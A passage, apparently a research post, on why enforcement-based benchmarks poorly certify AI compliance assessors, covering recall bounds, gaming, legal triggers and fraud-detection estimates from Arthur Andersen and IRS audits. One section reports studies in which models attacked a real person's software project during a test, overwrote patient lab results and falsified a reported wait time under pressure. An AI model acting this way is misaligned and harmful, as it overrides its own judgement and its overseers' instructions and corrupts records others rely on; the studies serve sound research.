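Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. In the questions with new case figures, the wrong amounts were within about 5% of the correct tax, which may have made them harder to reject. When Gemini had to calculate the exact tax, the drop was smaller, from 81% to 73%.

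A third test is to use outcomes from after a model's training cutoff, the point where its training data end, because the model can't remember them. In Fezzi's study, the AUC of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.844 on the main set of trials to 0.647 on 136 trials whose outcome the registry recorded after the model's cutoff. The model may have done worse because it couldn't remember these outcomes, but the newer trials may also have been harder to predict. The AUC of Claude Opus 5.5 fell almost as far, from 0.899 to 0.722, even though 93 of the 136 trials had ended before its own, later cutoff.

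The date used to sort cases also matters. Sorting trials by when their results appeared did not separate those a model had seen from those it had not, because the outcomes were often known earlier. The same problem arises with enforcement cases. The Luxembourg court ruled on Amazon's fine in March 2026, but the fine had been public since 2021, so the training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff could cover the case well.

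### Would neutral wording be enough?

Benchmark developers can reply that wording is easy to fix. Hu and colleagues had already told Grok to use neutral words, although leaked verdicts may still be one reason small models scored highly. Watson and colleagues offer some support for this reply. When they retrained their model without the giveaway phrases, its score fell by less than a point, and they conclude that it had found genuine legal information in the rest of the text.

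That conclusion may be right, but the experiment can't rule out hindsight. Every summary came from a finished judgment, so the remaining text still contained only facts that a judge had thought worth recording. For example, "A university removed a pregnant student from a training programme" has no loaded words, but it also leaves out the attendance codes, handbook and vague emails about appointments that a live situation might include.

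Neutral wording would not fix the mix of sources in PrivaCI-Bench either, because a model could still distinguish a neutrally worded enforcement case from a company's privacy policy.

Finally, each test item includes a rule that someone has already matched to the facts. Nothing in the university's files indicates that the relevant rule is sex discrimination law rather than the rules on attendance or student records. Demir tested a related difficulty by removing the correct statement from 1,670 CaseHOLD items and adding the option "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still chose one of the wrong statements in 38% to 86% of those items. An assessor with the same tendency could find a violation of whichever rule it was given.

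## What a score can certify

Suppose a vendor reports that its compliance assessor flags 95% of the violations in a set of enforcement cases, and a hospital decides on that basis to trust the system with compliance. Getting from the score to that decision takes five premises:

1. The labels are right.
2. The recorded violations represent the violations that never reached the record.
3. The written cases resemble live situations.
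4. A system that judges conduct well also behaves well when it acts.
5. Conditions stay the same once the hospital starts using the system.

Developers introduce label errors when they count unexamined conduct as lawful, and written cases are easier than live ones because officials chose the facts with hindsight. But even with perfect labels and raw documents, the hospital could not learn from the test set about missed violations, the system's own conduct or the effects of relying on it.

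### Adding the missed violations

Every violation is either caught or missed. An assessor's recall on all violations is therefore a weighted average of its recall on the two groups, and the detection likelihood c supplies the weights:

overall recall = c × recall on caught + (1 − c) × recall on missed

The test measures only recall on caught violations. Recall on missed ones could be anything from 0% to 100%, and putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values that overall recall could have. Researchers estimate from an episode of sudden scrutiny that about a third of corporate fraud comes to light. With c = 0.33, the bounds are:

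lowest: 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0 = 31%

highest: 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 1 = 98%

Of 1,000 violations, the assessor flags about 314 of the 330 that enforcement caught and anywhere from none to all of the 670 it missed. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data limit the total flagged to a range but don't determine its exact value.

More enforcement cases would not narrow the range of 31% to 98%, because its width of 67 points is 1 − c, the share of violations that go undetected. They would reduce only the margin of error on the 95% figure, which is about two and a half points either way with 330 caught violations and would be less than one point with ten times as many. Even a perfect score on caught violations would be consistent with overall recall anywhere from 33% to 100%.

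Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, describe the same problem in databases of AI incidents, which favour highly visible events. They recommend bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, and note that the range widens as the unreported share grows. For an assessor that scores 95% on caught violations, the bounds vary with c like this:

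| Share of violations caught | Lowest overall recall | Highest overall recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 19% | 99% |
| 33% | 31% | 98% |
| 60% | 57% | 97% |
| 80% | 76% | 96% |

These figures overstate how much the test can certify, because authorities drop some of the violations they catch and do not publish others. If only half of the caught violations reached the test set, the effective c would be about 0.17 and the range would be 16% to 99%.

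Two assumptions can narrow the range for overall recall without new data. First, missed violations are probably no easier to recognise than caught ones, since somebody recognised the caught ones. If so, recall on missed violations, and therefore overall recall, is at most 95%. Second, missed violations probably look at least as suspicious as lawful conduct. If so, an assessor that flags 5% of lawful cases should flag at least 5% of missed violations, which raises the lower bound on overall recall to 35%.

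A range of 35% to 95% is still too wide for most purposes, and both assumptions can fail. If a clinic secretly sells its patient list, the sale may be obvious to anyone who reads the contract, even though no patient noticed it. People who hide a violation may also keep tidier files than people who comply.

If auditors found a fair sample of 50 violations that authorities had missed, those cases would narrow the range for overall recall more than any number of enforcement cases could. If the assessor flagged 30 of the 50, its recall on missed violations would be about 60%, or 46% to 72% with the margin of error, and its overall recall would be between 62% and 80%.

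### Knowing the rule and keeping it

A score for judgement is weak evidence that a system will behave well on its own. This matters when a hospital lets the system send letters or move patient data, but not when a privacy officer asks it for a verdict and then decides what to do.

In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project that one of these people maintained. No harm resulted.

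During the incident, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, each indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was live. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

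With about four additions, most of the model's answers described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person, but the model still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm, so in many runs the model could have given the right answer but never raised the question.

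The experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks, and the models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about the models' training needed to check this. If they are right, a compliance benchmark is poorly suited to detecting the problem because it consists entirely of direct questions.

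Office work can produce a similar gap. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents performance targets that they could not meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data. Across twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero to 62.8%. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when the researchers showed it to them afterwards.

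*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used matching questions to compare a model's judgement of what someone should do with its own action in that person's place. In one of the 248 scenarios, a hospital administrator must report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but the bonus that funds the administrator's job depends on a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that the administrator should report the true figure. When prompted to act as the administrator, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. The model acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks.

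Part of that gap may come from the format, since the model could reason in writing before it judged but had to choose its action with a single letter. Letting it think about the stakes before acting brought its actions closer to its judgement. But the format can't explain why the gap was larger under pressure than in matching scenarios without pressure.

The gap also depended on training. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same Llama 3.1 base. Meta's model had the gap, but the test detected none in Ai2's. A buyer therefore can't subtract a standard allowance from an assessor's score, and has to test the conduct of the particular system after each round of training.

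The field of law may also matter. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open models recognised a practice as harmful and still gave guidance on it: 13% for corruption, 39% for labour abuses and 79% for surveillance.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested nine models on audit work under pressure from a client. None yielded significantly when the client asked for a lower estimate, and eight escalated the matter when the client hinted at a job offer. Auditing standards are explicit on both points. The models' behaviour diverged where the standards left room for judgement.

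This suggests that good judgement carries over best when the rule is explicit and the situation makes it obvious that it applies. The agents that Lichkovski and colleagues tested often broke explicit rules of EU law, but their users made ordinary requests that didn't signal a legal problem, whereas a client who asks an auditor for a friendlier number makes the problem almost explicit.

### When the score becomes a target

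Conditions can change after deployment. Legislatures amend rules, and authorities change their priorities, as the SEC did with unsaved business messages. The assessor can also change what people do, because its users will try to get good scores from it.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which introduces a compliance benchmark for teams of agents, argues that agents learn to optimise the success that evaluators can observe and neglect compliance that nobody measures. The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Enforcement cases are especially vulnerable to this, because a system that learns from them may learn to predict penalties instead of violations. It can then give a plan a low risk score because the plan is likely to be lawful or because a violation would be hard to detect. Suppose that a hospital group can run its publicity campaigns in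 one of two ways:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a campaign breaks the law | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that authorities catch a violation | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a caught violation | 5% | 2% |
| Violations per 1,000 campaigns | 100 | 400 |
| Caught | 50 | 20 |
| Missed | 50 | 380 |

A system that predicts penalties will rate plan B as safer, although plan B breaks the law four times as often. A manager who always picks the option with the lowest risk score will choose plan B even without intending to break the law more often, and so will an agent whose training rewards low scores.

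Caught violations would then fall from 50 to 20, which would look like progress, while actual violations rose from 100 to 400. The test would also become less informative because the detection likelihood would fall from 50% to 5%. For an assessor that still flagged 95% of caught violations, the lower bound on overall recall would drop from 48% to 5%.

An assessor that applied the law to the facts would rate plan A higher, but a high score on caught violations doesn't show that the hospital has bought such an assessor. The amount of harm depends on how freely users can choose between plans and how often they rely on the score to decide. If a hospital consults the assessor only once, about a plan it has already chosen, the score will have little effect on which plan it uses.

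### Uses that the evidence supports

A low score is more informative than a high one. Recorded violations tend to be ones that somebody could recognise, and a written decision presents the relevant facts in order. An assessor that fails on such material is unlikely to do better with a year of unsorted email. The bounds support this too. If an assessor flags only 70% of caught violations and c is 0.33, its overall recall can't exceed about 90%, even if it flags every undetected violation. This reasoning holds only if the labels are right, so a developer should read the failed cases before attributing the low score to the assessor.

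A fixed set of cases is also good for regression testing, which means checking whether a new version has lost an ability. If an update lowers recall on the same 330 violations from 95% to 88%, the new version misses about 23 more of them, and the developer can look at each one. The set's unrepresentativeness matters little for this purpose, because both versions were tested on the same cases. An improvement is harder to interpret, since the new version's training data may include the decisions.

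Li, Fung and colleagues set similar limits on their own benchmark. They say it can be used to compare models on the same scenarios and to run regression tests within a product family, but not to estimate how often incidents will occur in use or to certify safety.

Undetected violations are not a problem when a bank only wants to predict penalties, because the label "no penalty" is correct for every unpenalised case, even where the conduct was illegal. But the bank should not describe the result as a measure of compliance.

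### Do authorities decide what counts as a violation?

A defender of enforcement-based tests can question whether there is such a thing as a violation that no authority has found. Laws use words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", and nobody knows exactly what these require until a regulator or court applies them to a case. Some legal theorists have long treated the law as whatever officials and judges will decide. On that view, an assessor that agrees with their decisions 95% of the time is right about the law 95% of the time, and the 670 missed violations are only a matter of opinion.

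Much of this is right for vague standards. Before anyone has ruled on a clinic's password policy, there may be no settled answer to whether it was an appropriate safeguard. Nobody can count the undetected breaches of a standard if no one has settled what violates it, so c itself is uncertain for such rules.

But when an authority decides a case, it also settles what the rule means for everyone else. Once a regulator rules that a clinic may not sell its patient list without permission, a second clinic that does the same thing breaks the same rule, even if nobody notices. The decision is a reason to count the second clinic's sale as a violation.

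Regulators treat a violation as existing before they find it. When Chinese regulators announce a corporate fraud, for example, they often date it to an earlier year.

An authority may take no action against someone because it is short of staff rather than because of how it interprets the law, and it makes no decision about a sale it never hears of.

The reply also has to specify whose decisions count, and when. The SEC, for example, now rejects the legal interpretation it relied on when it imposed penalties over unsaved messages. A final court ruling is a firmer basis for a label than a settlement that the next administration may disown. The reply is therefore a good reason to trust labels based on final decisions, but it doesn't narrow the range of 31% to 98% for undetected conduct that those decisions clearly cover.

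### A law that waits for accurate AI

These distinctions could affect when laws take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose that legislatures pass some AI safety rules in advance but have them apply only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger. It is meant as a compromise between people who fear premature regulation, since compliance costs would be low from the day the rules apply, and people who fear late regulation, since the law would already have been passed.

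Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without authorisation. It covers models that were expensive to train and that would make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could do the following:

- determine whether the law covers a given model;
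- keep both its false-positive rate and its false-negative rate to 1% or less;
- do this for any affected firm, on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produce a summary that a person can easily review.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer the wording as an illustration, with placeholder figures. In their shorter version for Lawfare, they acknowledge that nothing in the clause forces the secretary to make the determination, so a hostile administration could delay the law indefinitely. A secretary in a hurry could also make the determination too early by accepting a vendor's benchmark result, because the clause doesn't specify which cases the two error rates refer to.

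Suppose a legislature attached the same limits to a privacy rule and authorities caught a third of all violations. A false-negative limit of 1% would require a recall of at least 99%. The vendor's assessor, which detects 95% of caught violations, would fail even if it detected every uncaught one, because its overall recall would be only about 98%. An assessor would need to detect at least 97% of caught violations to have any chance of meeting the limit. Even a perfect score on caught violations wouldn't prove that it met the limit, because it could still miss every uncaught violation and have an overall recall of 33%.

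Meeting both limits might also achieve less than legislators expect. If 1% of 10,000 cases are violations, a system with error rates of exactly 1% for both violations and lawful cases flags 99 of the 100 violations and 99 of the 9,900 lawful cases. Half of its flags are false alarms, so the required human review is needed to tell them from the real violations.

### Fifteen out of fifteen

Small tests cannot establish error rates as low as 1%. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) tested a compliance agent they built for Canada and Quebec on 15 short texts in French, ten of which contained violations. The agent, which runs on an open model from OpenAI, gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and flags any text that scores 0.80 or below. It classified all 15 correctly.

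The researchers calculated how much worse the true rates could be, using 95% intervals:

| | Result | Could be as low as |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 15 of 15 | 80% |
| Recall | 10 of 10 | 72% |
| Lawful texts passed | 5 of 5 | 57% |

A perfect result on this test is therefore compatible with a false-negative rate of 28% and a false-positive rate of 43%.

The texts were also easy to classify. A language model wrote them as statements by invented governments, and one announces a total embargo on medicines, including those for civilians, "immediate and without appeal". Several of the lawful texts name the treaty or statute they comply with. Every violation scored 0.05 or less and every lawful text at least 0.90, so almost any cut-off would have produced the same perfect result. The test therefore provides no information about borderline cases.

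The score also doesn't show that the agent used the law, because the agent received the same short summary of the legal documents with every text and the researchers didn't run it without the summary. They acknowledge these limits and conclude that the test shows the system works as designed but doesn't measure its accuracy in realistic conditions.

More texts would narrow the intervals. To be 95% confident that a system misses at most 1% of violations, a tester needs 299 violations with no misses, or 473 with one. The same limit on false positives requires the same number of lawful cases. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the benchmark by Li, Fung and colleagues, committed no deliberate violations in 40 scenarios, but the researchers still put the upper limit on its failure rate at 8.8%.

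More texts would not make the labels more reliable. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault assigned the labels themselves, without an independent annotator, so nobody can tell how often another expert would have disagreed. If the error limit is 1% and an annotator gets 3% of the labels wrong, a perfect assessor will appear to make errors in 3% of cases and fail, while an assessor that shares the annotator's mistakes will pass.

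### Evidence that could satisfy a trigger

A convincing test for a privacy rule would start with several hundred violations and at least as many lawful cases, drawn from everyone the rule covers, regardless of whether an authority had caught the violations. At least two experts would label each case independently, and the tester would report how often they disagreed. The AI system would work from the documents a real user would give it. If firms planned to let it act as well as judge, the tester would also need to check how it behaves under pressure.

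The export law poses a harder problem because it can't have an enforcement record, since nobody can break a law that hasn't taken effect. Experts would have to assess real AI models, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that current methods for this depend heavily on manual work. The law may also cover fewer than 299 models worldwide. In that case, no test on real models could demonstrate a false-negative rate of 1%, and the legislature would have to accept a looser limit or rely on constructed examples.

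Evidence from before the trigger would also go out of date. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms that properly use an approved tool could face fewer inspections, or that authorities could presume they complied unless proven otherwise. They would deny these benefits to firms that mislead or manipulate the tool, and they want regulators to be confident that it works in deployment.

Fewer inspections would make confidence in an approved tool harder to justify. Suppose the tool misses sales of patient lists, which authorities also rarely find. If inspectors make fewer visits to firms that use the tool, they will find even fewer of these sales. The next enforcement record will then contain fewer of the violations that the tool gets wrong, and the tool's score on that record may go up.

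## Random audits and sudden scrutiny as measures of what is missed

To estimate what enforcement misses, researchers need a group of people or companies examined much more closely than usual for a reason other than suspicion. Tax authorities create such groups when they audit taxpayers at random. The collapse of an auditing firm created one among US companies, and the estimate that about a third of corporate fraud comes to light is based on that episode.

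### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Public companies pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. In 2001, about a fifth of large US public companies used Arthur Andersen, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. Andersen collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. Short sellers and journalists were also searching these companies for scandals like Enron's.

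Dyck, Morse and Zingales treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to divide companies into groups researchers can compare. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, published in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, they compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

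The first date matters because scrutiny normally deters offenders, which makes a rise in cases hard to interpret, as in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model. But nobody had expected Andersen to fall, and a company that had already falsified its accounts couldn't undo that, so the amount of past fraud stayed fixed while scrutiny increased.

The equation that connects caught violations with all violations holds for each group. Write A for former Andersen clients and N for the others:

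Pr(fraud and caught | N) = Pr(fraud | N) × Pr(caught | fraud, N)

Pr(fraud and caught | A) = Pr(fraud | A) × Pr(caught | fraud, A)

Only the left sides are visible. But suppose that both groups committed fraud equally often, and that all the fraud at former Andersen clients came out. Then the two fraud rates cancel when one line is divided by the other, the chance of being caught in group A is 1, and what remains is the detection likelihood under ordinary scrutiny:

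detection likelihood = caught rate at other companies / caught rate at former Andersen clients

The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from their totals and ratios.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements (corrections of published accounts), except for clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
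| Shareholder suits over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC releases on accounting misconduct | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of the share of fraud that is detected is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to find problems in the accounts. Of the 189 cases used, 168 are restatements. The familiar statement that a third of corporate fraud is detected is therefore based mostly on companies that had to correct their books, which can happen without fraud.

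### Testing the two assumptions

If either assumption fails, the ratio has to be adjusted:

detection likelihood = ratio × share of fraud exposed at Andersen's clients × (fraud rate at Andersen's clients / fraud rate elsewhere)

If Andersen's clients had committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies, the ratio of 0.33 would imply a detection likelihood of 0.5, because some of the extra fraud found at those clients would be due to their conduct rather than the scrutiny.

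That worry is natural because a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice (a conviction overturned on appeal). Dyck and colleagues therefore compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000, before the collapse. Andersen's clients had slightly lower detection rates on three measures and a slightly higher rate of restatements, at 16.4% against 13.7%. Chance could explain all four differences.

Equal rates of caught fraud are weak evidence, though. If Andersen had been a lenient auditor, its clients might have cheated more but been caught less often, which could have left the rate of caught fraud unchanged. The researchers also used two scores that rate how suspicious a company's published accounts look, whether or not the company was caught cheating, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on them. This is better evidence, although one of the scores was designed to predict SEC cases and so also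 depends on caught misconduct.

Krishnan and Visvanathan found more earnings manipulation at clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, than at clients of its rivals there. When Dyck and colleagues compared similar companies across Texas, they found no difference. Andersen also had more utilities and fewer banks among its clients than other auditors, but leaving out industries one at a time did not change the results much.

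A placebo test repeats a comparison at a time when the supposed cause is absent. In this case the period was 2004 to 2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients had faded. If those clients were simply more dishonest, they should still have been caught more often. The ratios for those years were 0.98 for SEC releases, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for shareholder suits, where 1 means no difference between the groups. None was far enough from 1 to rule out chance. The 0.63 is still a concern, because it rests on 53 cases and is fairly close to the 0.47 that the researchers attribute to scrutiny. The result for restatements is more reassuring, and restatements supply most of the evidence for the 0.33 figure.

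The placebo test also checks whether the new auditors only found frauds early that would have come out anyway. If so, the other companies' frauds should have surfaced after 2003, when Andersen's former clients had few left to find, and the ratios should have risen well above 1, but they did not.

The assumption that all fraud at Andersen's former clients came out is almost certainly too strong. Kohlbeck and colleagues estimate that a quarter of these clients changed audit firms but kept the same audit partner, who may have been reluctant to expose old mistakes. Some frauds are also invisible to an auditor. Shareholders of Sotheby's, for example, sued because the auction house hadn't told them how much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. A new auditor who checked every invoice might have found nothing wrong.

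If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, the detection likelihood falls from 0.33 to 0.26. Companies that had never used Andersen also faced more scrutiny after Enron, so people probably caught more fraud there than in a normal year. Both errors make ordinary enforcement look better than it is, so the researchers treat 0.33 as an upper bound. That bound assumes the two groups were equally honest. If they weren't, the figure could be higher.

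### One large company in ten

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large US companies engaged in conduct that later led to a shareholder suit for securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues divide this by 0.33 and conclude that 10% of large companies were committing such fraud in any given year, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%.

This step takes a detection rate estimated mostly from restatements and applies it to shareholder suits. The ratio for the suits alone, 0.47, would give about 7% instead of 10%. The researchers prefer 0.33 because they think the extra scrutiny missed many cases like Sotheby's, which makes 0.47 too high. That is reasonable, but the 10% then depends on a judgement about which kinds of misconduct have similar detection rates.

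The result also concerns alleged fraud. Legally, fraud requires intent, which only a court can establish. Companies settle these suits before a verdict, and they have a strong reason to, because their executives' insurance doesn't pay if a court convicts them. Companies named in SEC releases typically neither admit nor deny the allegations. Suits that settle for at least $3 million, the study's threshold, probably have some substance, but a developer who labelled them "violation" would be treating a settlement as a court's finding of fraud.

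The estimate was different in the 2014 draft, also titled *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, which concluded that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. Calculations that use a detection rate of 0.33 should therefore be repeated with 0.25.

### Audits by lottery

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has audited some returns at random since 1964, usually every three years at first, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007). The current scheme, the National Research Program, dates from 2000.

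The sample is stratified, meaning the IRS sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and tax credits, then picks at random within each group. It can audit a larger share of a small group that interests it, as long as it weights each audited return by the number of returns it represents. If the IRS audits one in 100 returns in one group and one in 10,000 in another, each audited return counts as 100 returns in the first group and 10,000 in the second.

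Most audits work differently:

| | Random audits | Suspicion-led audits |
|---|---|---|
| How the IRS picks returns | By chance within each group | By risk scores, fixed rules or an examiner's judgement |
| What examiners check | Nearly every line | Often a few issues, mostly by post |
| Share of audits for tax year 2014 | About 2% | About 98% |
| Whom the results describe | Everyone who filed a return | People whose returns looked suspicious |

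When a tax agency chooses audits based on suspicion, its enforcement record reflects those suspicions as well as taxpayers' conduct. Researchers can separate the two using random audits of the same population.

### What suspicion does to the record

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 suspicion-led audits that followed. They combined these with 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

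The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the difference in audit rates with two formulas, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it. North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race, supported both tendencies. This partial identification produced a range narrow enough to be useful, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the lower end, the rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

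Much of the difference arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or middle incomes. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants (again using the lower estimate). It selected most of these claimants by computer, without using race as an input.

Perhaps Black claimants simply underreported more tax. The suspicion-led audits can't settle this, because they reveal underreporting only on the returns the IRS chose. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule, a standard formula for turning a conditional probability around:

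Pr(audited | group, amount) = Pr(amount | audited, group) × Pr(audited | group) / Pr(amount | group)

"Amount" is the tax a person underreported. The two terms in the numerator come from suspicion-led audits, but the denominator describes everyone in the group, and only random audits can supply it. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, and 30% of the audited returns understate tax by more than $5,000. If random audits show that 10% of all returns in the group understate tax by that much, such a return has a 30% × 2% / 10% = 6% chance of being audited.

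Elzayn and colleagues made this calculation for the credit's claimants and found that Black claimants were more likely to be audited at every level of underreporting, so differences in the amount of tax underreported could not explain the gap.

The researchers then treated the randomly audited returns as a small population in which they knew the truth, and tried out other ways of choosing whom to audit. Each rule selects the same share of claimants as the IRS did, 1.45%:

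| Whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest underreported tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had chosen audits to find the most underreported tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The actual pattern looks much more like a search for overclaimed credits, which official documents describe as the aim of the main audit programme for these claimants. The racial gap in audits is also larger than a perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce, and the researchers suspect that errors in the IRS's predictions contribute. For example, the birth records it uses to check a child's parentage more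 often lack the father's name when the taxpayer is Black.

The choice of target also changes which violations enter the record. Hidden business income appeared in 86% of the returns with the largest total underreporting, but in only 27% of those with the largest overclaimed credits. Wrongly claimed dependants, usually children, appeared in 27% of the first group and 80% of the second. A benchmark built from audits that look for overclaimed credits would therefore contain many family disputes over who may claim a child. An assessor could do well on it and still be poor at recognising hidden business income, which accounts for the largest sums.

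Cost may be one reason such a record persists. Auditing a claimant of the credit who has substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but their simulations leave out some practical limits, such as which issues examiners can resolve by post.

### The price of looking at random

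Random audits are expensive and unpopular. Laffie reports in *National Research Program* that the IRS abandoned its earlier random audit scheme amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusiveness. The IRS had hoped the replacement would be less intrusive, but in the first round examiners still chose nearly 90% of 46,007 cases for a face-to-face audit.

The sample has since shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to around 4,000, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS attributes the reduction to a lack of resources. The sample used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit and now includes fewer than 500. If a quarter of claimants had made an error, the margin of error in a simple random sample would grow from less than 2 percentage points to almost 4.

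The IRS now uses AI models to get more out of the smaller sample. In a typical year, 1,500 of the 4,000 audited returns come from a sample in which every return has some chance of selection. The other 2,500 are returns for which the models predict a large change in tax. Auditing those returns may recover more money, but the audits are again led by suspicion, even though the IRS runs them under its research programme.

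Random audits cost more per violation found when violations are rare. If 1% of clinics sold their patient lists, an agency that audited 4,000 clinics at random would find about 40 sellers at best, and would disrupt about 3,960 clinics that had sold nothing.

Results also arrive late. The IRS published its estimates for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Its projections for 2022 still rest largely on those audits, as the IRS explains, so they depend on the assumption that people's honesty hasn't changed. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in autumn 2025 was delayed, and it still hadn't appeared when Bell (2026) wrote *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* in September 2026. The IRS also opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*,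 a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. The share of violations it catches has probably fallen since the last random audits with published results.

### Where neither method works

Choosing audits at random requires a list of everyone who could be audited. The IRS can't select returns that were never filed, and it makes no estimate for income from illegal activities. It has also relied on calculation instead of random sampling for large corporations. A privacy regulator would likewise be unable to select companies it has never heard of, such as a data broker that buys patient lists without registering anywhere.

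Inspectors must also be able to recognise a violation once they have the documents. When the IRS adjusts for what its random auditors overlook, its estimate of individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and GAO notes that complex partnerships and offshore accounts may hide still more. Even when an auditor finds unpaid tax, the IRS often can't tell fraud from an honest mistake. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) therefore uses simulations to estimate the government's losses from tax fraud, which it puts at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

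Sudden scrutiny takes researchers little work, because other people do the investigating, but they can't arrange it when they need it. It also produces few cases. In the Andersen study, auditors exposed only seven frauds at the firm's former clients, so one or two more would have changed that ratio noticeably. Researchers can use sudden scrutiny to estimate the share of violations that ordinary enforcement would have missed, but not to identify them. If the ratio is right, about 34 of the 51 restatements at Andersen's former clients would have stayed hidden under ordinary enforcement.

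Most bursts of scrutiny also violate the assumption that the organisations under scrutiny are as honest as the others. HHS, for example, reviews organisations that report large data breaches, and careless clinics probably have more breaches. Comparing the violations found there with those at other clinics would therefore probably understate how likely ordinary enforcement is to detect a violation. Suppose investigators find violations at 10% of clinics with a breach, while ordinary enforcement finds them at 2% of the rest. The ratio gives a detection likelihood of 0.2, but if clinics with breaches break the rules twice as often, the true figure is 0.4.

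A better opportunity would arise if a software company used by many clinics went bankrupt and they all had to open their records to a new supplier. The researcher would still have to show that those clinics had been no worse than others before the bankruptcy.

### Why one third is not a general rate

A detection rate of 0.33 may not hold in other settings where the rate is unknown. University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports Dyck's speculation that the ratio is not very different in Canada, which seems plausible for a neighbouring country with similar companies and auditors. There is much less reason to expect a similar rate for violations of privacy or safety law.

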